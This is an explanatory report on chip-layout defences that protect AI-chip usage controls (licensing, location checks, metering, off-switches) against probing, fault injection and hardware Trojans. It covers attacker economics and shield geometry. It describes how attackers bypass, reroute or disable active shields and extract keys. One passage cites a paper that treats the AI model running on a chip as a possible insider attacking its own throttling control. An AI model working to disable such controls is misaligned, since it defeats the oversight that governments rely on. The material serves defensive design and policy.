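# Chip-layout defences against probing, fault injection and hardware Trojans as protection for usage controls on AI chips

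## Usage controls on AI chips and the ways a chip can be physically attacked

A usage control is a function built into an AI chip that reports, limits or blocks what the chip's owner does with it. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed chips that refuse to run without a current licence, give evidence of which country they are in, keep a count of their own work, or shut down when an authority withdraws permission. Much of the interest in these controls comes from export policy. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but some chips get past the restriction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chip maker Nvidia, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026 that he believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). A control built into a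 chip would remain in it even if the chip were smuggled. Some researchers also hope such controls could one day let governments check that their rivals are keeping to an agreement on AI.

Chip security usually protects a device's owner from somebody else, such as a thief or a hacker, but with these usage controls the owner may well be the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, treats this as a different threat from the one most chip security was built for. The owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Good cryptography is not enough, because someone with the right laboratory equipment may be able to open the package and read a key off a wire, or cut the wire that carries the stop signal.

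Chip-layout defences are one way to counter that kind of attack. A chip's layout specifies where each logic cell sits and how each wire runs. A designer can arrange the cells and wires so that sensitive wires are hard to reach and little room remains for someone else to add circuits.

### The four main controls

Offline licensing works roughly like prepaid credit on a phone. The chip runs at full capacity only while it holds an unspent licence, a small digital file that permits a set amount of work. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which it keeps in memory that nobody can rewrite. Each licence names the one device that can use it and carries a serial number that rises with every issue, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. A meter on the chip counts the work done, and when the allowance runs out, the chip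 stops or slows down until the operator loads a new licence. So the chip has to store the issuer's public key, its own identity number, the last serial number it accepted and the count so far. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but it must stay unaltered, because an owner who could replace it with their own could issue licences at will.

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server times the round trip. If the trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, or about 150 kilometres for every millisecond. This limit defines a circle around each server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Internet traffic is slower than light and takes detours, so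 these circles reliably contain the chip but are very wide. Researchers have worked out formulas that turn delay into a tighter estimate, but these estimates are easier to fool. As O'Gara and colleagues note, an owner who rents a private fibre line can get replies back faster than ordinary traffic would allow, which makes the chip look nearer than it is. Slowing the replies down gains the owner less, since a regulator can assume the worst about a chip whose location is unclear.

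A stolen key would defeat location verification, however accurate the timing. If the owner can read a chip's private key and load it onto a second chip in a permitted country, the second chip can respond in place of the first, which is somewhere else. The chip therefore has to hold a secret key and compute signatures with it without exposing it.

Usage metering counts some measure of a chip's activity, such as clock cycles, uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to memory or between chips, or energy. James Petrie, one of O'Gara's co-authors, has argued for clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with and a decent proxy for the number of operations in a training run. To report a total, the chip signs it with its own private key, so that a regulator can tell which chip the figure came from. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers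 to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and signed counts could support such a report. The chip must store the signing key and a running total that survives a loss of power. It also needs an intact wire from the thing counted to the counter, because even a secure counter records nothing if its input is cut.

An off-switch stops the chip, or slows it until it is not worth running. O'Gara and colleagues treat this mostly as the last step of some other control, as when the chip throttles itself after a licence expires or a regulator deactivates a chip found in a prohibited country. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketches a security module that blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware (the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts) and, where the rules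 require one, its licence are valid and up to date. This is better than a switch that waits for a "stop" message, because an owner can block the message. In either case, the chip has to store a key for checking the message and some record of its current state. The decision is finally carried out by an electrical signal that enables the chip or restricts it, so an attacker who controls that signal can bypass the cryptography.

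O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a cap on how many chips an owner may connect together. It uses much the same mechanisms but has an extra weakness, which is that an attacker needn't break every chip, because a few compromised chips could connect groups that are supposed to be separate.

### What an AI chip is made of

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). The factory forms billions of transistors in a shallow layer at one surface of a silicon disc. Above them it builds the wiring, a stack of metal layers, often more than a dozen, separated by insulator. Wires on the lowest layers are very fine and mostly join neighbouring cells. Wires on higher layers are thicker and carry power, clock signals and long-distance connections. A net is one complete electrical connection, and it may climb through several layers,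 run some distance and come back down.

The frontside of a chip is the face that carries the wiring, and the backside is the opposite face of bare silicon. In an accelerator, the frontside faces down because manufacturers turn the chip over and solder its wiring side to the package beneath. This arrangement, known as flip-chip, allows thousands of short connections for power and data. Stacks of memory chips sit beside the processor, and a shared base layer, the interposer, carries the wires between them. The processor's backside faces up and presses against a cooler, which is necessary because these chips draw hundreds of watts.

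Removing the cooler therefore exposes the back of the chip (or a lid over it) to an attacker, while the front stays buried in the package. Anything a defender adds over the back has to let the heat out.

Designers of modern chips write a description of what the circuit should do, and software turns it into a long list of standard logic cells and the nets that join them. Another program then positions the cells and draws the wires, a step called place and route. It optimises for speed, power and area, but ordinarily not for security. A wire that carries a secret key may therefore end up on an upper layer with nothing above it, simply because there was space. The program also leaves gaps between the cells, because packing a large design completely full would leave too little room for the wires. A designer who knows which wires and cells matter can correct both problems before the chip is made.

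A chip's layout is fixed once the chip is made, so layout defences cannot protect the accelerators already in data centres. O'Gara and colleagues similarly criticise all controls that need a redesign, because they may take several years to reach production while the stock of chips without them keeps growing.

### How people attack a chip physically

Probing means reading signals inside a working chip, either by making electrical contact with a wire or by shining light on the circuit and measuring the light that comes back. It happens after manufacture, normally once the attacker has the chip. The attacker usually wants a secret, such as the private key used in a location check.

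A circuit edit is a physical change to the wiring of a finished chip. The standard tool is the focused ion beam (FIB), a laboratory instrument that removes or deposits material at nanometre scale. Chip companies use it to try out repairs on prototypes. An attacker can use it to disconnect an alarm, bypass a check or expose a buried wire for probing. Each chip must be edited separately, and a mistake can destroy it. This is a much bigger obstacle for a smuggler with thousands of accelerators to unlock than for someone who needs a single key.

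In fault injection, an attacker manipulates a running chip's supply voltage or clock, or exposes the chip to electromagnetic pulses or light, to make it compute incorrectly. The attacker might want a signature check to pass when it should fail, or a counter to stop advancing. This attack also happens after manufacture. It may leave no mark, so a chip that passes a visual inspection may still have run for months without a valid licence.

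A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added during design or manufacture. The attacker has to be in the supply chain, for example an employee of the design firm, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or someone at the factory. A Trojan might leak a key or switch off a check when a particular signal arrives. It is harder to arrange than an attack on a bench, but if it gets into the master patterns that the factory prints from, it will be in every chip in the production run, which no circuit edit can achieve.

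Software flaws threaten usage controls as well, and no arrangement of wires will fix a bug in firmware.

Some trends are making physical attacks on chips easier, and others are making them harder. Focused ion beams and scanning electron microscopes are getting cheaper, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and attackers can use the methods that manufacturers need for inspecting and modifying chips to find defects. But features keep shrinking, the number of metal layers keeps rising and packages are getting more complicated, which makes a particular wire harder to find and hit. The same complexity makes a Trojan harder for the defender to find. O'Gara and colleagues also note that much of the existing research concerns smart cards and small controllers, which are low-power devices. Nobody has tested the known protections extensively on chips that run at gigahertz speeds and are built from several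 pieces of silicon, so results from the low-power devices may not hold for them.

### What "tamper-resistant" and its relatives mean

Vendors use these words loosely, so it is worth fixing them. O'Gara and colleagues define them as follows:

- **Tamper-resistant:** the measure raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, but not all of them.
- **Tamper-evident:** the measure doesn't prevent tampering, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice that an attack has happened.
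- **Tamper-responsive** (their own word is "tamper-respondent"): the system takes some action when it detects tampering, such as deleting its keys if someone opens the enclosure.

A "tamper-proof" measure makes tampering impossible with the means available to any relevant attacker, but it is doubtful that anyone can perfectly guarantee this.

On this definition, "tamper-resistant" means very little unless someone specifies the attacker and the budget. A protection that stops a small reseller but delays a national laboratory by no more than a few weeks could still be called tamper-resistant. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the chip, and it doesn't deter an owner who doesn't mind being found out. Tamper response can fail when the power is off, because sensors that need electricity stop working. O'Gara and colleagues say that some research will need stricter definitions, but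 these are good enough for reading a specification critically.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Many of the parts needed for a usage control are already on sale. CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the necessary features, though for other purposes. For example, on-chip mechanisms keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google uses such mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. In firmware, the feature most similar to a licence check is secure boot, which refuses to start a device unless its firmware has a valid signature. Intel also sells licences, through Intel On Demand, that unlock functions of chips customers already have. In hardware, O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 accelerator has dedicated circuits for encrypting its traffic with the host computer, and that modern GPUs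 already track many of the quantities a meter would need.

These features mostly lack protection against the chip's owner. CNAS warned that the commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to build a version with adequate hardware security.

The control closest to wide use is software. Nvidia said in a statement on November 30, 2026 that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency. The tool is free and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).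 It should work well with customers who cooperate with audits, but it is less clear what it does about a server that has already disappeared, beyond showing that the server has stopped reporting.

In Congress, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exporters of advanced AI chips to be able to verify where the chips are. It is not yet law. By July 2026 there was a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed from a lawmaker,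 and the text of the defence bill was expected within days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures look likely to become law. The other two measures concern sales of chips and of chip-making equipment, and would not add anything to the chips themselves.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily put anything new on a chip, even if it passed. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). That version defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. The Commerce Department would choose among them, would have at most a year to impose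 the requirement, and would have to rely on techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. Rehman objects that a year is too long and that inspections are useless if the owner knows about them in advance. For physical protection, however, a year is too short, because even CNAS's most optimistic estimate for hardened hardware is longer. If the final text is similar, the likely result is location software plus site visits.

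The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Both accounts come from Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's version. In its November statement, which is friendlier than the association's letter, Nvidia offers to work with Congress on smuggling and expresses confidence in lawmakers to set limits on exports.

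Other objections are stronger than infeasibility. O'Gara and colleagues worry about false alarms, and even rare ones would add up in a large cluster. If each chip wrongly reported tampering once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 would produce nearly three false alarms a day, and any of them could interrupt a training run. Enclosures also make cooling and repairs harder. Customers may fear for their trade secrets or suspect a back door. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a way into encrypted calls, but privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from wide adoption. CNAS replies that licences and voluntary proofs need no secret monitoring. This is a fair answer to concerns about surveillance, but it doesn't help a customer who worries that a foreign government could stop its computers, because an operating licence is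 meant to allow that.

The conflicting claims about feasibility may be mostly compatible. A chip that answers location queries when its owner cooperates is feasible now, and Foster's account of what Nvidia told him is easy to believe if it refers to this kind of chip. It is much harder to build one that still reports its location accurately after its owner has spent a month altering it with a focused ion beam.

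## Deciding what to protect and against whom

Nobody can shield every wire on an accelerator, because shielding takes up space that the chip needs for its ordinary work. A designer therefore starts by listing the assets, meaning the cells, nets and stored values that the usage control can't work without. The designer then works out who might attack them, how many chips that attacker would need, and what the attacker would gain.

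### Secrets, and things that must stay unaltered

An asset needs secrecy if an attacker could exploit it by reading it, and integrity if an attacker could exploit it by changing or disabling it. For example, a private key needs secrecy, while a usage counter needs integrity but can be public. A designer who confuses the two may hide the counter's value but leave the wire that updates it exposed.

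| Asset | What it needs | What an attacker can do after defeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret licence key that many chips share | Secrecy | Forge licences for all of those chips |
| Private key unique to one chip | Secrecy | Sign false locations or usage reports in that chip's name |
| Issuer's public key | Integrity | Substitute another key and issue licences |
| Chip's identity number | Integrity | Use one licence on many chips |
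| Record of used licences | Integrity | Use the same licence again |
| Record of the oldest firmware allowed | Integrity | Load old firmware that has no licence check |
| Meter, and the wires that feed it | Integrity | Run work that the chip doesn't count |
| Clock | Integrity | Make a time-limited permission last longer |
| Random number generator | Integrity | Make the chip repeat an old request, so that an old licence fits |
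| Licence check and the signal it controls | Integrity | Run the chip with no licence |

Most of these come from two designs by James Petrie. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a licence check that a chip company could add through a firmware update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small licence-checking circuits spread across each chip. The clock comes from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which recommends tamper detection for both the clock and the processor that checks the rules.

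Some assets depend on others. In Petrie's firmware design, the issuer's public key sits inside the firmware, where secure boot (the signature check at start-up) keeps an owner from changing it. Shielding the stored key without also protecting secure boot would let an owner replace the key. The signature check would also accept older firmware that the manufacturer signed before there were licences, so the chip needs a record of the oldest version it may run, and this record must only ever move up. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 already has such a record, and suggests storing the used licences in the same sort of one-way memory. This memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, which would limit how many licences a chip could accept in its lifetime.

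The more chips share a secret key, the more an attacker gains by extracting it. Suppose the licence check uses symmetric cryptography, in which the same key both makes and checks a signature. Every chip that can check a licence then contains the key needed to forge one. If a million chips share that key, the attacker needs to read it from only one, and can ruin that chip and several others while practising. The attacker can then use an ordinary computer to forge licences for the rest.

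If each chip has its own key, extracting one key compromises only that chip. Petrie's main off-switch design uses public-key cryptography, so the chip stores only a public key and there is no secret to extract. This doesn't work for location checks or signed usage reports, which need a private key on the chip.

Defeating an integrity check usually means working on each chip separately, but some attacks spread as easily as a leaked key. If the manufacturer signs a firmware release that has a security hole, an owner can exploit the hole indefinitely on any chip whose version record still allows that release. A hardware Trojan that disables the check can affect a whole production run.

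The most valuable secrets are the private keys with which the issuer signs licences and the manufacturer signs firmware. These are kept off the chip, so a thief who gets hold of one doesn't need to attack the chip physically. Petrie suggests making several regulators sign each licence jointly, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft unlocks only one batch. The issuer must also avoid losing its keys, since chips that can't get new licences will stop working permanently. Chip layout can't prevent the theft or loss of these keys, so anyone paying for an expensive layout defence should ask about key storage first.

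### Who the attacker is

The CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers distinguishes three adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very keen to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and don't care whether they are discovered. O'Gara and colleagues use the same scheme.

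An attacker's budget and fear of discovery don't always go together, but the scheme treats them as if they did. A small reseller with a crate of smuggled accelerators has little money, but has already broken the law, probably somewhere that inspectors can't go, and so has little reason to worry about leaving scratches on the package. Such an attacker doesn't fit any of the three settings. It is safer for a specification to state the budget and the attitude to discovery separately.

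*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers by who they are, which makes it easier to guess what equipment they have. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules will mostly attack the firmware and the licence logic. Well-funded groups outside government can also carry out some physical attacks, such as disturbing the supply voltage during a licence check or inferring a key from the chip's power consumption, because the tools are sold commercially. States have laboratories for analysing failed chips, and can edit circuits and probe wires.

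Petrie's off-switch is designed to resist an attacker who falls between Ansari's last two groups. The attacker is a secret project outside government, with perhaps $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise, that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Petrie also considers a state that attacks openly, but calls that the "ambitious" threat model.

A published defence can be good and still assume the wrong attacker for usage controls. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes built-in monitors that detect attacks which flip bits in an AI model. Its threat model excludes microprobing, on the grounds that microprobing defeats all hardware without tamper resistance equally, and leaves hardware Trojans to other defences. That scope is reasonable for protecting a customer's model from hackers, but the monitors offer little protection against a customer with a probe. Ratings for smartcards and security modules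 also rest on assumptions about the attacker.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that existing proposals concentrate on people who should not have the chip, and adds the AI model running on it as a possible insider. Because a model has no ion beam with which to probe or alter the wiring, keeping the control out of reach of software matters more against this attacker than careful wire layout.

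### Four situations and what each demands

The purpose of a usage control determines how many chips an attacker must defeat and whether the prospect of detection deters them. Petrie and Aarne (2025) work through four cases in *Part II* of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Their proposal combines a processor that checks how an accelerator is running with an enclosure that protects against tampering.

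In domestic oversight, a government regulates the AI developers in its own country. Petrie and Aarne treat these developers as covert adversaries, who might cheat if they could do it unnoticed. Any employee could turn whistleblower, so only a few trusted people could know about the plan. If there are random inspections, the company has to make its tampering very hard to see or limit it to a few chips that it can plausibly report as lost. Hiding a large training run would usually take many more chips than the company could safely alter. The risk of detection is therefore a strong deterrent, but it doesn't always work. Petrie and Aarne mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars so that they wrongly passed emissions tests.

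In treaty verification, the chips provide evidence that a country is keeping its promises. The country is again a covert adversary, because a government willing to break the treaty openly would have no reason to fool the verifiers. The risk of detection deters it, and it has to alter many chips to gain much. Both CNAS and Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence can be enough in such cases. But a state can assign hundreds of specialists to an attack, and it may have helped design or make the chips. That would give it a chance to plant a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. Petrie and Aarne concede that defending against such weaknesses with any confidence may be very difficult.

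Treaty enforcement is harder still, because the chips' limits must hold even after the government has decided to ignore them. The government can then attack the chips openly, with thousands of experts, and detection does not deter it. To escape a licensing scheme, a state might have to modify thousands or even millions of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the attack succeeds.

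Researchers disagree about whether a state could physically edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers this economically implausible, even for a very capable state, and worries more about a back door planted during design or manufacture. Petrie and Aarne think a state might manage to set up a systematic process, depending on how often the modification succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes. Ansari gives no figures for these, so Petrie and Aarne's more cautious view seems the better one to write into a specification. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) likewise warned that nobody can guarantee a system against an adversary who organises an attack on an industrial scale.

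In the last case, the chip's owner is the victim, and the defences protect its AI systems from others. The attacker might be a foreign intelligence service or a rogue employee who wants a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Compromising one chip may be enough to steal them. The risk of detection might discourage an employee who fears prison, but it will do little to deter an intelligence service, and nobody can take the weights back once they have been copied.

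The same chip may end up in more than one of these situations. For example, a company might buy an accelerator under domestic rules and then sell it to a smuggler who doesn't care about detection. The designer can't predict this and can't change the layout after the chip is made, so the specification has to cover the hardest situation in which the control is supposed to work.

### When an attack pays

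Petrie and Aarne consider a control "secure enough" if circumventing it would not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder even though verification was imperfect. The example is unfortunate because the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after signing the Convention.

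The flexHEG memo sets a much stricter standard. It requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even through highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. The memo argues that penalties may be pointless once a violation has led to a catastrophe.

The two standards differ mainly in how they treat harm to other people. "Secure enough" compares the attacker's costs with the attacker's gains and ignores what everyone else might lose. That is acceptable for ordinary smuggling, where a few hundred unlocked chips are a nuisance, but much less so if a single evader could do irreparable damage, because deterring most actors would then not be enough. However, nobody has shown how to meet the memo's standard. In practice, designers can raise the cost of an attack, and they need to know which costs matter.

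An inequality makes this clearer. Let *F* be the attacker's fixed cost, which covers equipment and the work of finding out how to defeat the control. Let *c* be the additional cost of each chip, *N* the number of chips, and *v* the value to the attacker of unlocking one chip. The attack pays only if

*F* + *N*·*c* < *N*·*v*

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has a fixed cost *F* of $50 million and a further cost *c* of $20,000 per chip, and that each unlocked chip has a value *v* of $30,000 to the attacker. Unlocking 10,000 chips costs $250 million and brings in $300 million, a profit of $50 million. Unlocking 1,000 chips costs $70 million and brings in $30 million, a loss of $40 million. The attacker breaks even at *F*/(*v* − *c*), or 5,000 chips. If the defender can raise *c* to $26,000, the break-even point rises to 12,500 chips, and unlocking 10,000 loses $10 million. If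 *c* reaches $30,000, the attacker can't make a profit with any number of chips.

When an attack covers many chips, the cost per chip makes up most of the total, because the attacker pays *F* once but *c* for every chip. With the original figures and 100,000 chips, the fixed cost comes to only $500 a chip. The defender could wipe out the profit either by raising *F* twentyfold, from $50 million to $1 billion, or by raising *c* from $20,000 to $29,500.

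This is also why shared keys are dangerous. Once the attacker has extracted the key, *c* falls to almost nothing. Even if the extraction costs $1 billion, the attack pays for itself after about 33,000 chips. Sharing each key among fewer chips helps, because the attacker has to repeat the extraction for each batch. If extracting a key costs $10 million, the cost per chip is $10,000 when 1,000 chips share the key, but only $100 when 100,000 do. Firmware flaws and Trojans also have a *c* close to zero, which supports Petrie's view that the most important attacks to prevent are those that an owner can apply cheaply to thousands of chips.

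The value *v* is what the attacker gains compared with the next best option, such as renting computing power abroad or buying slower chips legally, rather than simply the price of a chip. If those options are good, *v* is low and modest protection may be enough. For a state with no other source of advanced chips, *v* could be far above the market price. Petrie's billion-dollar project would cost $100,000 for each of its 10,000 chips, so it makes sense only if each unlocked chip is worth more than that to whoever is paying.

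*c* includes the cost of failed attempts, which is easy to forget. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each attempt costs $8,000 and that half of them ruin a chip worth $12,000. Each unlocked chip requires, on average, two attempts and one ruined chip, so *c* is $28,000 rather than $8,000. A covert adversary must also count the expected penalty for discovery, which grows with the number of altered chips an inspector might find. For an open adversary, this extra cost is zero.

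Layout can raise both *F* and *c*. Hiding the wire that an attacker wants raises mainly *F*, because the wire is in the same place on every chip made to the same layout, and someone who has found it once knows where to look on the others. Measures that make each edit slow, or likely to ruin the chip, raise *c*. Petrie proposes placing the transistors of the licence check right next to transistors that do essential work, so that a slip breaks the chip, and repeating the check in thousands of places, so that a single edit achieves nothing. Petrie also suggests giving the checking circuit several different layouts, which should mean that an attacker who has mastered one still has to work out the rest.

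It is unknown how much these measures would add to *c*. Ansari notes that nobody has fabricated either the off-switch or the flexHEG design, or tested them against physical attacks, so there are no measured costs to put into the inequality.

When an attacker needs only one chip, as a thief of model weights may, *N* is 1 and the attack is profitable if *F* + *c* is less than the secret is worth. A measure that raises only the fixed cost *F*, such as hiding a wire, is then as useful as one that raises the cost per chip *c* by the same amount. This also applies to a key that many chips share, because the attacker has to extract it only once.

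## Covering sensitive wires against probing from the front

The simplest way to make a wire hard to reach from the front of a chip is to run other wires over it. The chip can keep checking that these covering wires are intact. But an attacker can still reach the sensitive wire if their focused ion beam (FIB) can make a hole narrow enough to fit between two covering wires without touching either.

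The usual measure of a FIB is its aspect ratio, the depth of a hole divided by its diameter. A hole 2,000 nanometres deep is 400 nanometres wide at the top at a ratio of 5, and 200 at a ratio of 10. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding*, say that the best instruments reach about 30 when they only remove material. Wang, Shi and colleagues take 10 as the maximum for probing, because the attacker also has to bring the signal to the surface through a metal contact, which is hard to form in a very narrow hole. They add that attackers can rent a FIB or buy a used one at low cost. Shrinking the chip's features doesn't prevent these attacks, since FIB resolution has kept pace.

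### How an active shield works

An active shield is a mesh of wires, usually on the top metal layer, that carries a constantly changing stream of bits. A pattern generator sends the stream through the mesh and a copy through a lower layer, and a comparator checks that the two match. If a hole cuts a mesh wire, the comparator detects the mismatch and raises an alarm, and the chip erases its secrets or shuts down.

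The pattern has to be unpredictable, or an attacker could feed the comparator a forged copy. The shield in *Cryptographically secure shields* (2014) therefore generates its pattern with a small cipher called SIMON.

A conventional shield takes up at least one whole metal layer. Gao and Forte (2022), in *iPROBE-O*, put the figure at one or two layers and say that the extra circuitry can more than double the area of a design. Thales' product page, *Active Shield*, gives a typical area increase of less than 3%. Both area figures may be right, because the pattern generator is about the same size whatever it protects. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a conventional shield added 17,755 gates to each of two small encryption circuits, which originally had about 10,300 and 8,900 gates. The same addition would be negligible on an accelerator with billions of transistors. The loss of metal matters more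 there, because the chip needs its upper layers to distribute power. A designer can reduce this loss by shielding only the small block that contains the usage control.

Attackers have defeated active shields on real products, including smartcards. *Probing Assessment Framework and Evaluation of Anti-probing Solutions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three ways of doing so. In a bypass attack, the attacker goes between the shield wires. In a reroute attack, the attacker gives the shield signal a substitute path, so that cutting the original wire has no effect. The attacker can also disable the shield by editing the circuits that control it or respond to its alarm.

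*Random Active Shield* (2012) attributes some of these failures to shields whose geometry was easy to guess, and proposes routing the wires irregularly. This should slow down someone seeing the chip for the first time, but it gives little extra protection against an attacker who has the layout, either from an insider at the factory or from taking other chips apart. In the earlier cost inequality, irregular routing therefore raises the fixed cost *F* much more than the cost per chip *c*.

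### Sensors and split signals

There are three main alternatives to comparing digital patterns.

An analog shield measures electrical properties of its mesh, such as capacitance or delay, and raises an alarm when they change. It needs less circuitry than an active shield. However, ordinary variation in manufacturing and operating conditions can hide an attack or look like one, and this problem gets worse as chip features shrink.

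A probe-attempt detector makes similar measurements on the sensitive wires themselves. According to the Technical University of Munich's page *Invasive Attacks*, touching a wire with a probe adds a capacitance in the femtofarad range (a femtofarad is 10<sup>-15</sup> farads), which slightly slows signals on the wire. Gao and Forte consider such detectors well suited to long data buses, but warn that normal differences between chips can hide such a small change.

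A *t*-private circuit splits each sensitive bit into *t* + 1 pieces, so an attacker needs *t* + 1 probes in the same clock cycle to recover it. The circuit doesn't try to detect the probes. For example, with *t* = 2 the circuit draws two random bits, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, and represents the secret bit *x* by three pieces: *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and *x* ⊕ *r*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *r*<sub>2</sub>. (The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match.) Any two of the pieces look random, but all three give *x*. However, the circuit's area grows with the square of *t*. Wang and colleagues' 2020 paper puts the practical limit for an attacker at eight simultaneous probes, so a designer who relied on splitting alone would need *t* to be at least 8. The attacker could also tamper with the source of the random bits.

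*Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, a guide for chip designers, points out that frequent false alarms from attack sensors make a product unreliable, and that an attacker may set off the sensors deliberately to stop the product working.

### Measuring what a shield leaves open

Wang and colleagues' 2019 paper measures the protection of a wire by its exposed area, the part that an attacker could reach from directly above without cutting a covering wire. The paper models the hole as a cone with its point on the target. The hole is therefore wider where it passes through the shield than where it reaches the target. It cuts a shield wire completely if its centre lies within a distance *d* of the wire's far edge, where

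*d* = (*D* − *T*) / 2*R*

*D* is the depth from the shield layer to the target layer, *T* is the thickness of the shield wire, and *R* is the aspect ratio of the FIB. The formula uses the far edge because the hole has to extend past it to cut the wire. In an invented example where *D* is 2,100 nanometres and *T* is 100 nanometres, *d* is 200 nanometres for an instrument with a ratio of 5 and 100 nanometres for one with a ratio of 10.

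Software marks this forbidden zone around every wire above the target and projects the zones down onto it. The part of the target left unmarked is the exposed area. A better FIB makes *d* smaller, which exposes more of the target.

This formula assumes that only a complete cut sets off the alarm. In practice, a damaged wire may deliver its signal late, and even a hole that passes very close to a wire can disturb it. An attacker who wants to be safe would leave a margin, which gives a second formula:

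*d* = *D*/2*R* + *W* + *S* + *M*

*W* is the width of the shield wire, *S* is the smallest gap the attacker must leave between the wire and the hole, and *M* is an allowance for wires that are made wider than planned, typically 10% of *W*. Another version, for an attacker willing to shave off part of the wire, replaces *W* with the smallest width that still carries the signal properly.

The same geometry gives a rating for the shield as a whole, which the paper calls "shield security". This is the highest aspect ratio that the shield can withstand:

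*R*<sub>max</sub> = *D* / (*P* − *W* − 2*M* − 2*S*)

*P* is the pitch, the distance from the centre of one shield wire to the centre of the next. The denominator is the diameter of the widest hole that fits between two wires with the necessary margins. A shield therefore gets a high rating if it is far above its target and its wires are close together.

The table below gives ratings for a target on metal layer 1, the lowest of nine in a 32-nanometre design library. The first column comes from the 2019 paper and assumes that the attacker has to leave a margin. The second comes from *A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding*, a shorter, earlier paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues, and counts only a complete cut. The third comes from *iPROBE*, in which Gao, Rahman and colleagues kept the first column's rule but reduced the density of the shield until the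 design software could fit all the wires in.

| Shield layer | Attacker must leave a margin | Only a complete cut counts | Margin rule, after fitting the wires in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (top) | 3.26 | 1.71 | not given |
| 8 | 4.47 | 3.10 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3.83 | 2.64 | 3.64 |
| 6 | 9.04 | 4.04 | 9.04 |
| 5 | 7.23 | 3.21 | 5.47 |
| 4 | 13.24 | 4.10 | 9.40 |

Under the margin rule, a shield on layer 9 withstands a ratio of 3.26 and one on layer 6 withstands 9.04. The layer 9 shield does worse because its wider gaps outweigh its extra height. It is eight layers above the target rather than five, which makes *D* roughly 1.6 times as large if the layers are about equally spaced. But the pitch is 2,432 nanometres on layer 9 and 608 on layer 6, so the gaps between wires are more than four times as wide on layer 9.

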